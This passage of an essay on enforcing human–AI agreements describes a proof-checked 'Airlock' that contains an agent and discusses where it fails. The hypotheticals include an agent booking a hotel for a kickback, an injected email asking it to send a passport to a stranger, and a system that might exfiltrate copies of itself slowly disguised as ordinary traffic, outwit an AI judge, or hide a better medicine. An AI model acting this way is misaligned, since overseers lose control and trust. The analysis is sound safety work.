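The parties could avoid most of this by agreeing only to terms that the system cannot break. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to do this with contracts written in a formal language. The AI agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside only through a fixed set of tools. To use a tool, it must attach a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove and runs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, so the more capable party does the difficult part.

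In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it receives an email telling it to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both actions without evaluating the agent's motives, because the agent would have to prove statements that are false.

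A human–AI agreement could enforce its cap on outgoing data the same way. Suppose the limit is 100 gigabytes a day and the system has already sent 95. If it asks to send 10 more, it can't prove that the total would stay within the limit, so the transfer doesn't happen and there is no breach to judge. Knowing how judges think would not help the system. The mechanism could also protect the AI from its human partners. In the travel example, the Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros and releases it once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, whether or not the family approves. A system that could collect its promised computing power this way would have less reason to fear a false accusation.

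The guarantee covers any agent, even a hostile one, but only if the proof checker and the Airlock's software are sound, the tool descriptions match the world, and the agent cannot get out by another route. The last condition is the most doubtful for a superintelligence, because OpenAI's agents have already escaped from restricted environments through previously unknown flaws. A system that was already running elsewhere when it signed would not be inside the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the method only for one agent under one contract.

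Formal terms leave out much of what people would want from an agreement. The cap on outgoing data is only a proxy for the rule that matters, that no copy may leave. A patient system could still send one out slowly, disguised as ordinary traffic. Some clauses require judgement, such as deciding whether a hotel suits a family. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", for example a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A superintelligence could study that model in advance and learn what persuades it, so the judge could still be outwitted. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms.

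Other terms would be impossible to write in formal language. Nobody has a precise definition of manipulating an official or giving misleading advice, and a superintelligence might do great harm through either without breaking any clause. A program that withheld payment until a new medicine passed a fixed test could not make the system try hard to find one, or detect whether the system was hiding a better one.
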